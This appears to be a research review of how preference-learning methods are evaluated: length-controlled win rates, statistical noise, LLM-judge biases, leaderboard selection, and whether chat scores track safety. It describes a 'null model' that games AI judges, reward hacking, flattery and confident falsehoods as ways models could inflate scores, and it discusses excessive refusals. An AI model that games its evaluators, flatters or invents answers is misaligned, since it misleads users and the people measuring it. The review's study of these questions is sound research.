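Early AlpacaEval rankings rewarded long answers. Snorkel's version of Mistral 7B, trained with DPO and set to submit the best of 16 attempts, had a raw win rate of 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Claude 3 Opus had 29.0%, with answers about half as long. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's.

They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With simpler letters than theirs, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the new model's answer to prompt $x$ is:

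$$P_x = \sigma\Big(a + c\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta_x}{s}\big) + k\,d_x\Big)$$

- $a$ is the new model's general advantage over the reference model.
- $\Delta_x$ is the length of the new answer minus the length of the reference answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts.
- $c$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so going from long to very long adds little.
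- $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the reference model, and $k$ measures how much that matters for this comparison.

The length-controlled win rate comes from the same fitted model with the length term set to zero:

$$\text{WR}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma(a + k\,d_x)$$

Suppose that $a = -0.4$ and $c = 0.8$, and that on a prompt with $d_x = 0$ the new answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the predicted chance of a win is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%. The 40% is a prediction from the regression, since nobody has shortened the answer and judged it again. Dropping the length term removes any advantage associated with length, including the part that comes from useful extra detail.

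Length control changed the rankings substantially. Snorkel's model fell to 30.0% and Opus rose to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues also told GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for that improvement is modest (p = 0.07).

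Length control created a new way to cheat. Cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were strong and about as long as the reference, gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of $c$, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

### How large a gain could be chance?

The 805 prompts are a sample of what people might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. For a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts, the standard error is at most:

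$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points at a 50% win rate, so a 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 points either way. It shrinks as the win rate moves away from 50%, to 1.4 points at 20%. The true standard error is somewhat smaller than the formula gives, because AlpacaEval 2 counts fractions of wins, which vary less than whole wins and losses. The formula is only a rough guide for length-controlled win rates, since those come from a regression.

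A paper usually compares two methods, each with its own error. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points. But both methods answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If ρ is the correlation between their results across prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 × √(2(1 − ρ)), assuming that both have win rates near 50%:

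| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference (points) | Lead needed for significance at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

A lead of one point is hard to tell from noise in all three rows. A lead of two or three points might be real, but readers need the paired calculation to know, and authors can do it with the judge's verdicts they already have. AlpacaEval's makers used paired tests. In version 1, 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, but those models had win rates from about 15% to 95%, a much wider spread than is usual among variants of DPO.

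The table helps interpret the conflicting results on SimPO and DPO. At a correlation of 0.5, the gaps of under two points in two of the papers are too small to count, but SimPO's leads in the papers by Meng's and Jang's groups are all large enough. Tuning could still explain those leads. For the other variants, the best evidence is Meng and colleagues' tuned comparison, in which many did no better than DPO. That group ran all the methods in the same set-ups, and a stronger DPO baseline made its own method look less impressive.

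A model's score varies with the random seed used in training, as well as with sampling error. Reporting the best of several runs also biases the score upward. If someone tries ten equally good settings on AlpacaEval 2 and reports the best, its score will be about 2.7 points too high if the errors are independent, and less if they are positively correlated.

MT-Bench is too small for this kind of comparison. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 20 well-known models and found that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 23% of pairs on MT-Bench, 83% on AlpacaEval 2 and 87% on Arena-Hard. Even on Arena-Hard, most models' intervals extend about 2 or 3 points each way.

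### Raising the score without improving the answers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, so a stronger judge helps against crude padding.

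It helps less against ordinary differences in style. In AlpacaEval's measurements for version 1, the GPT-4 judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 61% for human annotators. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators on 62% of comparisons, while a single annotator agreed with the others on 66%. So people, or at least paid crowdworkers, share the bias. AlpacaEval's makers suspected that their annotation process was partly to blame.

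Formatting matters on Arena-Hard too. Li, Chiang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B different style instructions and compared the scores before and after "style control", which extends the regression approach to headings, bold text and lists as well as length:

| Instruction to the model | Arena-Hard score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
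| Use as much Markdown formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use Markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the Arena-Hard score by 9 points, and banning formatting lowered it by 7. Many preference-learning methods are reported to produce gains of about that size. Style control removed the benefit of extra detail, but that benefit remains in the results of a paper that reports the plain score.

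GPT-4 may also favour its own way of writing. Zheng and colleagues found that it gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though the study had too little data to establish the cause. This possible bias matters for models trained on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 also rated the training answers.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) has the most extreme result. A "null model", which gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored 8.99 on MT-Bench in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The null model was a deliberate attack on the judge, and anyone who read a few of its answers would notice. It proves that a model can score highly without giving any useful answers, so training that optimises for a judge's scores could in principle drift some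 way in that direction without anyone intending it. It isn't evidence that preference-learning researchers cheat.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Human votes avoid the weaknesses of an LLM judge, but companies can still select the model versions that voters prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

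Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. That gap is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, and a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The size of the advantage with many versions is less clear, since the paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

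Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

Most of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. They first raised the unequal treatment with the Arena's operators in November 2024. In December the operators published a policy committing them to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues still found large differences in early 2025.

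Private testing matters little for the typical preference-learning paper, since Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab doing it. The result on training data matters more because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena. A group that trains on Arena conversations can gain many points on Arena-Hard by matching the style of the test, whichever preference-learning method it uses.

### Why use these tests at all?

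Chat benchmarks are cheap and fast. A run of AlpacaEval 2 costs less than $10 and takes about three minutes. Collecting 1,000 human comparisons for AlpacaEval cost about $300 and took annotators around ten hours. A small group comparing eight methods on four models can't afford human comparisons each time it changes a setting.

Chat ratings also detect improvements that capability benchmarks miss. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, which had no chat training, to a version they had trained on about 3,000 good conversations. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely moved (35.2% to 37.3%), but the MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Anyone who used both models would notice the difference. Zheng and colleagues interpreted the result as showing that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, so it also supports the sceptics.

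The main argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench questions 85% of the time, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. LLM judges' overall rankings of models match human rankings even more closely. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues, using a different set of 20 models, found 0.92 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's widely quoted figure of 98.6% applies only when both rankings use style control.

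These correlations come from models of very different quality. A benchmark can rank GPT-4 above a weak open model every time and still rank two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model unreliably. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's close to 100% of the time when two models were very different in quality, but about 70% of the time when they were similar, which is the usual case in preference-learning papers.

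These tests largely leave out safety, as their developers acknowledge. AlpacaEval's documentation warns against using it to decide whether to release a model, and lists "lack of safety evaluation" as one of three main limitations. Its leaderboard page invites other researchers to contribute safety tests. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their paper "largely neglects safety", and Chiang and colleagues said much the same of Chatbot Arena.

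Zheng and colleagues expected that similar methods could measure honesty and harmlessness if the judge were given a different instruction, but the prompts would have to change as well. Li, Chiang and colleagues kept offensive content out of Arena-Hard, which is sensible for a public dataset, but a benchmark without harmful requests can't test whether a model would comply with them.

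## Do higher win rates come with safer models?

The available evidence suggests only a weak link between a model's safety and its score on chat benchmarks that contain no harmful requests, so these benchmarks are probably not a useful guide to safety. There doesn't seem to be a fixed trade-off either, since some training runs have raised both chat and safety scores.

The most direct evidence comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025), which compared LLM judges' preferences with results on tests that have known answers. Feuer and colleagues also checked whether 19 papers on training methods and datasets relied entirely on LLM judges in the main text. Only one of the nine papers from 2022 and 2023 did, compared with seven of the ten from 2024. These were papers they happened to cite, so the count is only a rough sign of a trend.

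### What does the judge respond to?

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard but rewrote the judge's instructions. Their version asked for a verdict on five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and then an overall verdict. Each model therefore received six scores. They calculated how closely each criterion's scores tracked the overall scores across models, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. These are the averages for four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic:

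| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The table can't establish that judges choose by style and neglect safety. The judge gave all six verdicts in one reply, so a general impression of an answer could have influenced all of them. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, and Arena-Hard's prompts were chosen to exclude offensive content, so the judge rarely had a harmful answer to mark down.

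A second experiment gives better evidence about cause, because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers themselves. They took the answers of their best-scoring model, edited all of them in one particular way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The edits reduced the model's score by these amounts:

- Repetitive vocabulary: 8%.
- One important factual error in each answer: 13%.
- Much shorter answers: 63%.
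- A sarcastic tone: 96%.

In one answer, for example, advice to format data consistently became advice to format it inconsistently. A judge that penalizes such an error far less than a rude tone is a poor measure of honesty. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, while sarcasm affects nearly every sentence. Shortening an answer can also remove useful content. Feuer and colleagues didn't try making the answers harmful, which would have been the most informative edit for safety.

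### SOS-Bench before and after DPO

To measure safety separately from a judge's preferences, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style". It has 152,380 questions with known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Twelve of the tests concern safety, including XSTest, collections of jailbreak prompts, and tests for social stereotypes.

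The researchers started with three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different set of instructions: Magpie, Tülu or UltraChat. They then trained each version with DPO on UltraFeedback. The scores before and after DPO were:

| Instruction data | Arena-Hard | Safety | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
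| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

With Tülu, the Arena-Hard score nearly tripled while safety rose by 0.4 points, barely more than the 0.3-point margin of error on each score. With Magpie, both rose substantially. Safety didn't fall in either case, so these runs show a weak link between the two scores rather than a trade-off. World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

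The UltraChat result is less certain. An appendix compares five preference-learning methods from the same UltraChat starting point and lists DPO's safety score as 46.8, a fall of 1.1 points. It lists the 48.5 figure under a different method, IPO, so one of the two tables probably contains a mistake. All five methods raised the Arena-Hard score, but only IPO raised safety. The largest fall in safety was 4.8 points, for ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference learning in one step.

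Arena-Hard can also be a poor guide for choosing between the finished models. The Magpie model scores 40.8 on it, against 12.4 for the Tülu model. But the Tülu model is better on all three parts of SOS-Bench, by 2.1 points on safety, 2.7 on world knowledge and 6.0 on instruction following.

Feuer and colleagues found a similar disagreement among eight leading models on public leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. Eight models are too few to measure Arena-Hard's correlations well, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

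The study has several other limits:

- **One judge benchmark.** Arena-Hard was the only one in the experiments, because of cost. Feuer and colleagues expect others to behave similarly but advise against assuming so.
- **Small models.** The training experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less knowledge.
- **A narrow measure of honesty.** Feuer and colleagues used world knowledge to represent honesty, since a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model can know the truth and still deceive, and SOS-Bench wouldn't reveal that.
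- **A very mixed safety score.** One test of social stereotypes supplies 58,500 of the roughly 129,000 safety questions. If the average weights tests by size, as the paper's description suggests, that test makes up 45% of the score. Another test, WMDP, counts wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics as safe, so a model could score better just by forgetting some chemistry.

A half-point change in such an average could therefore hide a much larger change in how often the model helps with dangerous requests.

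### Are the best methods for chat also the best for safety?

A preference-learning paper usually compares several methods, so it would help to know whether their ranking on a chat benchmark predicts their ranking on safety. The paper on Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO) has data that can be used for a rough check. Li, Yin and colleagues published two scores for each of nine methods: the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of harmless answers to harmful requests. They did this for four starting models. The correlations between the two scores, calculated from their results, are:

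| Starting model | All nine methods | Without AAO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B Base | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.09 | −0.14 |

The last column leaves out AAO because its developers ran the comparison and it came first on both measures every time. With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. The check is also indirect, because the chat and safety scores come from separately trained models, so the correlations compare methods and not individual models. On Mistral-7B Instruct, every method scored above 97% harmless, which leaves little room for differences. Still, if the best method for chat were usually the best for safety, the correlations would probably be larger.

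### Does preference learning make models more trustworthy?

Unlike UltraFeedback, Anthropic's public preference data covers harmlessness, so one might hope that training on it would make models safer across the board. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this with about 100,000 of Anthropic's pairs and four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with either PPO or DPO. They ran five kinds of test before training, after fine-tuning and at the end:

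| Behaviour | Test | Result after training | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Recognise that 983 described actions are wrong | Missed cases fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% on average | Fine-tuning |
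| Privacy | Keep personal information secret, on 1,800 prompts | Leaks rose by 12% on average | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences likely to provoke toxic text | No clear change | – |

The toxicity result shows how the two stages can have opposite effects. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then push the model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones, which are more often toxic, and this roughly reverses the increase in toxicity from fine-tuning.

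A greater tendency to say yes may explain the results for both moral judgement and stereotypes. Every action in the moral test was wrong, so the correct answer to "is this against human morality?" was always yes, while the desired answer to the stereotype questions was always no. This tendency alone would therefore make a model better at moral judgement and worse on stereotypes. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggested a similar explanation for the stereotype results, that pairs about helpfulness teach a model to agree with users, but they didn't test it.

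The privacy test is also debatable. A user tells the model a piece of personal information, asks it to keep the information private, and then asks for it, so nobody else learns the secret. A failure shows that the model ignored an earlier instruction, but it's much weaker evidence that the model would give private information to a stranger.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju didn't measure win rates, but Rafailov and colleagues did, using DPO on the same collection of dialogues, and reported gains in helpfulness. Together, the studies make it plausible that a model can win more comparisons while becoming less truthful, but they don't show both changes in the same model. They also suggest that a better preference-learning loss wouldn't fix truthfulness by itself, since most of the decline came from the fine-tuning stage.

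### How do people and LLM judges treat refusals?

Refusals are the most obvious way safety could lose a model votes. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch used a classifier trained to recognise refusals to analyse nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. A companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm or norms, from technical ones, which cite limits such as a lack of live data. Pasch found that LLM judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals.

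Replacing an LLM judge with human votes could therefore make the incentive worse for safety, even though it removes other biases. The effect depends on the prompts. Scoring refusals leniently, as the LLM judge does, is useful when someone asks for help with a crime, but users are reasonably annoyed by a refusal when their request only sounds dangerous.

Two experiments outside Chatbot Arena help explain why people dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. Where refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation to them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, but people still preferred the made-up answers. The AI refused because it was unable to answer, not because the requests were harmful. But a model that honestly admits ignorance could lose votes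 to one that invents an answer.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged different ways of responding to a request. Flat refusals drew the most negative reactions. Partial compliance, meaning general information without the details needed to act on it, drew reactions closest to those for full compliance. The form of the response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. So voters may punish a justified flat refusal about as much as an unjustified one. Developers may lose fewer votes if their models give a safe answer that is still useful instead of a flat refusal.

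### Separating helpfulness from harm

If one preference label mixes two goals, a natural solution is to collect two labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this at Peking University. Their method works as follows:

1. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
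2. The researchers fit a reward model, $R$, to the helpfulness rankings.
3. They fit a cost model, $C$, to the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It learns to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, so zero marks the boundary.
4. They train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

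Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. This weight rises when the average $C$ is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the refusal scores 0.5, so training favours the harmful answer. At λ = 2, the harmful answer scores −1 and the refusal scores 2. If the model produces too much harm, λ keeps rising until refusals like this one score higher than harmful answers. Once the model is safe enough, λ falls, which reduces the pressure to refuse everything.

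Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, adding prompts from human attackers after the first round. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters' judgments put the final model 364 points above the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, on a scale like that of chess ratings. Those gains correspond to beating the original about 89% and 80% of the time.

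Dai and colleagues also tested whether the separate labels for helpfulness and safety were responsible for Safe RLHF's results. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference for the same first-round answers, conventional RLHF still made the model much more helpful, but improved harmlessness far less. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another less often on overall preference (61.7% of the time) than on helpfulness (69.0%) or safety (66.5%). Dai and colleagues then tried replacing the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights traded one goal for the other, and the moderate ones improved both by less than Safe RLHF did.

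This is good evidence that a model can gain on both goals, although Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers so often that it had a lot of room to improve. Some evaluation prompts came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, so new attacks might succeed more often. The limit also applies to the average harmfulness of answers, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. The method also lacks a formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical one. Another follow-up, SafeDPO, pursues the same goal without reinforcement learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

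### The Falcon experiment

Ordinary preference-learning methods can also make models much safer if the preference pairs concern safety. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B with 11 different losses on 47,077 pairs from a public dataset by the Safe RLHF group, always treating the safer answer as the preferred one. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, checked the answers, and the overall safety score rose from 57.64% to as much as 99.90%.

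The table shows some of the results. ALERT is a collection of harmful requests, and "attacks" are versions of such requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. MATH is a set of hard math problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Safe answers on ALERT (%) | Successful attacks (%) | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.4 | 45.6 | 1.2 | 38.7 |
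| ORPO | 66.4 | 33.1 | – | – |
| NCA | 98.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 37.1 |
| DPO | 99.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Robust DPO | 99.9 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 38.7 |
| IPO | 99.9 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 27.4 |

Alami and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and general ability, particularly in mathematics. Their evidence on mathematics is thin, because the original model solved only 1.2% of the MATH problems. A fall to 0.4% is a poor guide to what would happen to a model that was good at mathematics, and with NCA the score rose slightly. IPO's loss of 11 points on IFEval is more worrying, but safety didn't require it, since robust DPO was just as safe and lost nothing on that test.

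Alami and colleagues reported no win rates, so the effect on chat quality is unknown. They also didn't test for excessive refusal, so some of the 99.9% could be due to the model becoming too cautious to be useful.

### Does the data matter more than the method?

Training data probably matters more for safety than the choice of loss. In the Falcon experiment, safety data raised the ALERT score by at least 30 points with ten of the 11 losses, and their final scores were within five points of one another. In the Safe RLHF experiment, different labels for the same answers changed how much safer the model became. After training on UltraFeedback, Feuer and colleagues' Tülu model scored higher on Arena-Hard, but its safety was almost unchanged.

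The choice of loss can still affect safety. ORPO barely improved Falcon's safety, and it was also the least safe of five methods in Feuer and colleagues' appendix. Poorly chosen settings could explain either result, but the weakness is more credible because two separate studies found it. In Li, Yin and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B Base, the share of harmless answers ranged from 82.1% to 91.3% across methods trained on the same data.

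Most of the papers that copied SimPO's set-up kept UltraFeedback fixed and changed the loss, which is a sensible way to isolate the loss's effect. But if the data affects safety more than the loss does, the safety tests that Feuer and colleagues want reviewers to request would show only small differences between methods in many of these papers. The tests would mainly be useful for catching an exception like ORPO.

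### Flattery, deception and reward hacking

All the safety scores above come from fairly simple questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or whether the model agrees with a stereotype. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that average scores hide harder cases, in which the model should ask for more information or recognise that people reasonably disagree. For example, someone who asks for code to analyse a security vulnerability may be an expert with permission or an attacker. The best response could be to ask whether they are authorised, although a confident answer might look helpful and a refusal might look safe.

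Bao and colleagues wrote 91 such prompts and collected answers from four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. They present the pilot as a demonstration rather than a benchmark, and the low figures partly reflect their demanding standard. They didn't compare training methods, so the pilot can't show whether preference learning helps or hurts.

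None of these studies directly tests whether methods with higher win rates produce more flattery, deception or reward hacking. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's stereotype test comes closest to measuring flattery, but a general tendency to answer yes could explain its result. Researchers could test for flattery better by training the same model with several methods on the same data, then comparing each method's win rate with how often the model abandons a correct answer after a user objects. For deception, they could check whether the model makes false statements about things it answers correctly when asked neutrally.

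These gaps matter because such behaviours could raise a win rate, so a higher win rate could be a sign of them. A judge that takes only 13% off a model's score for a factual error in every answer does little to discourage confident falsehoods in training, and a judge that favours agreement would reward flattery.

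## What do reviewers ask authors to add?

Reviewers who think a preference-learning paper needs more evidence might ask for further tests of any kind, such as another dataset, a stronger baseline (an existing method to compare with) or an ablation (removing one part of a method to see how much it contributes). They might instead ask specifically for a named chat benchmark, such as Arena-Hard, or a safety evaluation, such as XSTest.

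Several groups have analysed large collections of reviews, mostly from ICLR, and found that reviewers comment on experiments and comparisons more than on almost anything else. None of the groups counted requests for named chat benchmarks or safety evaluations, so the evidence on those requests is indirect.

### Baselines, datasets and ablations

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected about 75,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had GPT-4o sort every weakness the reviewers mentioned into ten categories, such as novelty, experiments and writing, each with subcategories. On a small set of papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 84% of the time.

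Reviewers most often criticized experiments for weak or missing baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and results that others couldn't reproduce. They made many complaints about baselines and datasets in low-scoring papers, and also criticized those papers for unclear writing and poorly described algorithms.

Kargaran and colleagues also used the categories to predict each reviewer's score, which they grouped as low, just below the bar, just above it or high. Complaints about novelty carried the most weight in the prediction (0.47), followed by complaints about experiments (0.32) and the length of the weaknesses section (0.25). But the predictions weren't very accurate. On an accuracy measure that weights the four groups equally and has a maximum of 1, the full model scored 0.49, while a model given only the number of words the reviewer had written scored 0.43. So a complaint about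 experiments is only a weak sign that the reviewer will give a low score.

Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, give more detailed counts. They sampled 3,900 papers from ICLR (2017–2025) and NeurIPS (2021–2024), split about 14,100 reviews into single opinions, and used language models to sort the opinions into 23 subcategories. They also had a model rate how favourable each reviewer's comments on a subcategory were, and measured how closely that rating tracked the reviewer's overall score. These are some of the results:

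| Subject of the comment | Reviews that mention it (%) | Papers where at least one reviewer does (%) | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | 81.6 | 97.3 | 0.43 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 55.7 | 91.2 | 0.36 |
| Originality of the method | 45.2 | 80.3 | 0.44 |
| Improvement on the state of the art | 18.8 | 45.3 | 0.41 |
| Statistical rigour | 6.7 | 20.0 | 0.26 |
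| Ethics, including harms and misuse | 5.6 | 15.4 | 0.15 |
| Real-world and societal impact | 2.6 | 7.5 | 0.19 |

The percentages include praise as well as criticism, so they aren't counts of requests. But comments on comparisons seem to be mostly complaints, since reviews that mention comparisons have overall scores about half a point lower, on average, than reviews that don't. The difference is only 0.05 points for reviews that mention improvement on the state of the art. Deng and colleagues chose their papers to cover low, middling and high scores evenly, so their sample over-represents very good and very bad papers.

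A third group, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result in *Beyond Rating* using different categories. They split reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS into individual points and sorted them into eight types. Experiments and soundness (whether the evidence supports the claims) made up the largest shares of both strengths and weaknesses.

The requests a paper receives depend heavily on who reviews it. Deng and colleagues found that one reviewer covers 5.1 of the 23 subcategories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together cover 9.2. Authors can't know in advance which subjects their reviewers will pick, so they have a reason to include any test a reviewer might plausibly ask for, at least if it costs as little to run as AlpacaEval 2.

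Some of the complaints are also mistaken. Deng and colleagues looked for cases in which authors disputed a reviewer's point and the area chair's summary seemed to side with the authors. They found at least one such case in 37% of reviews, and most of the disputes came from misunderstandings or details the reviewer had missed. The 37% is rough, because human checkers agreed with the automatic verdicts only 67% of the time, and only half the time for rejected papers.

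### Requests without a reason

A request for another experiment can be sensible. If someone claims that a new loss works for language models in general but tests it on only one, a reviewer should ask for a test on another. The worry is about reviewing heuristics, which are quick reasons for criticising a paper, given without any argument specific to it.

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, looked for such heuristics in 684 reviews of 476 papers, all submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2022. GPT-4 searched the "weaknesses" sections and picked out 1,776 passages that might contain one. Two PhD students with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of them, mostly using a list of heuristics that ACL Rolling Review warns its reviewers against. A more senior researcher settled their disagreements.

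The most common heuristic was asking for extra experiments without proper justification. The next most common were complaints that the work wasn't novel enough and complaints about language errors. Most of the passages were one sentence long.

This is direct evidence that some reviewers ask for more experiments out of habit, but it doesn't show how many do. GPT-4 had already selected the passages as suspicious, so the ranking applies to likely heuristics, not to reviews in general. The labels are also partly a matter of opinion. The two students' agreement started at 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and reached 0.52 only after Purkayastha and colleagues clarified the definitions and added examples. A new pair of annotators reached 0.48.

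Reviewers wrote these passages in 2022, before DPO or AlpacaEval existed, so none of them can have asked for today's chat benchmarks. Reviewers were already in the habit of asking for more experiments before the leaderboards appeared.

### Do reviewers ask for chat benchmarks by name?

Large studies of reviews can't show what reviewers ask authors to add, because their categories are too broad. "Please add Arena-Hard" and "please test on a second medical dataset" would both count as comments on experiments.

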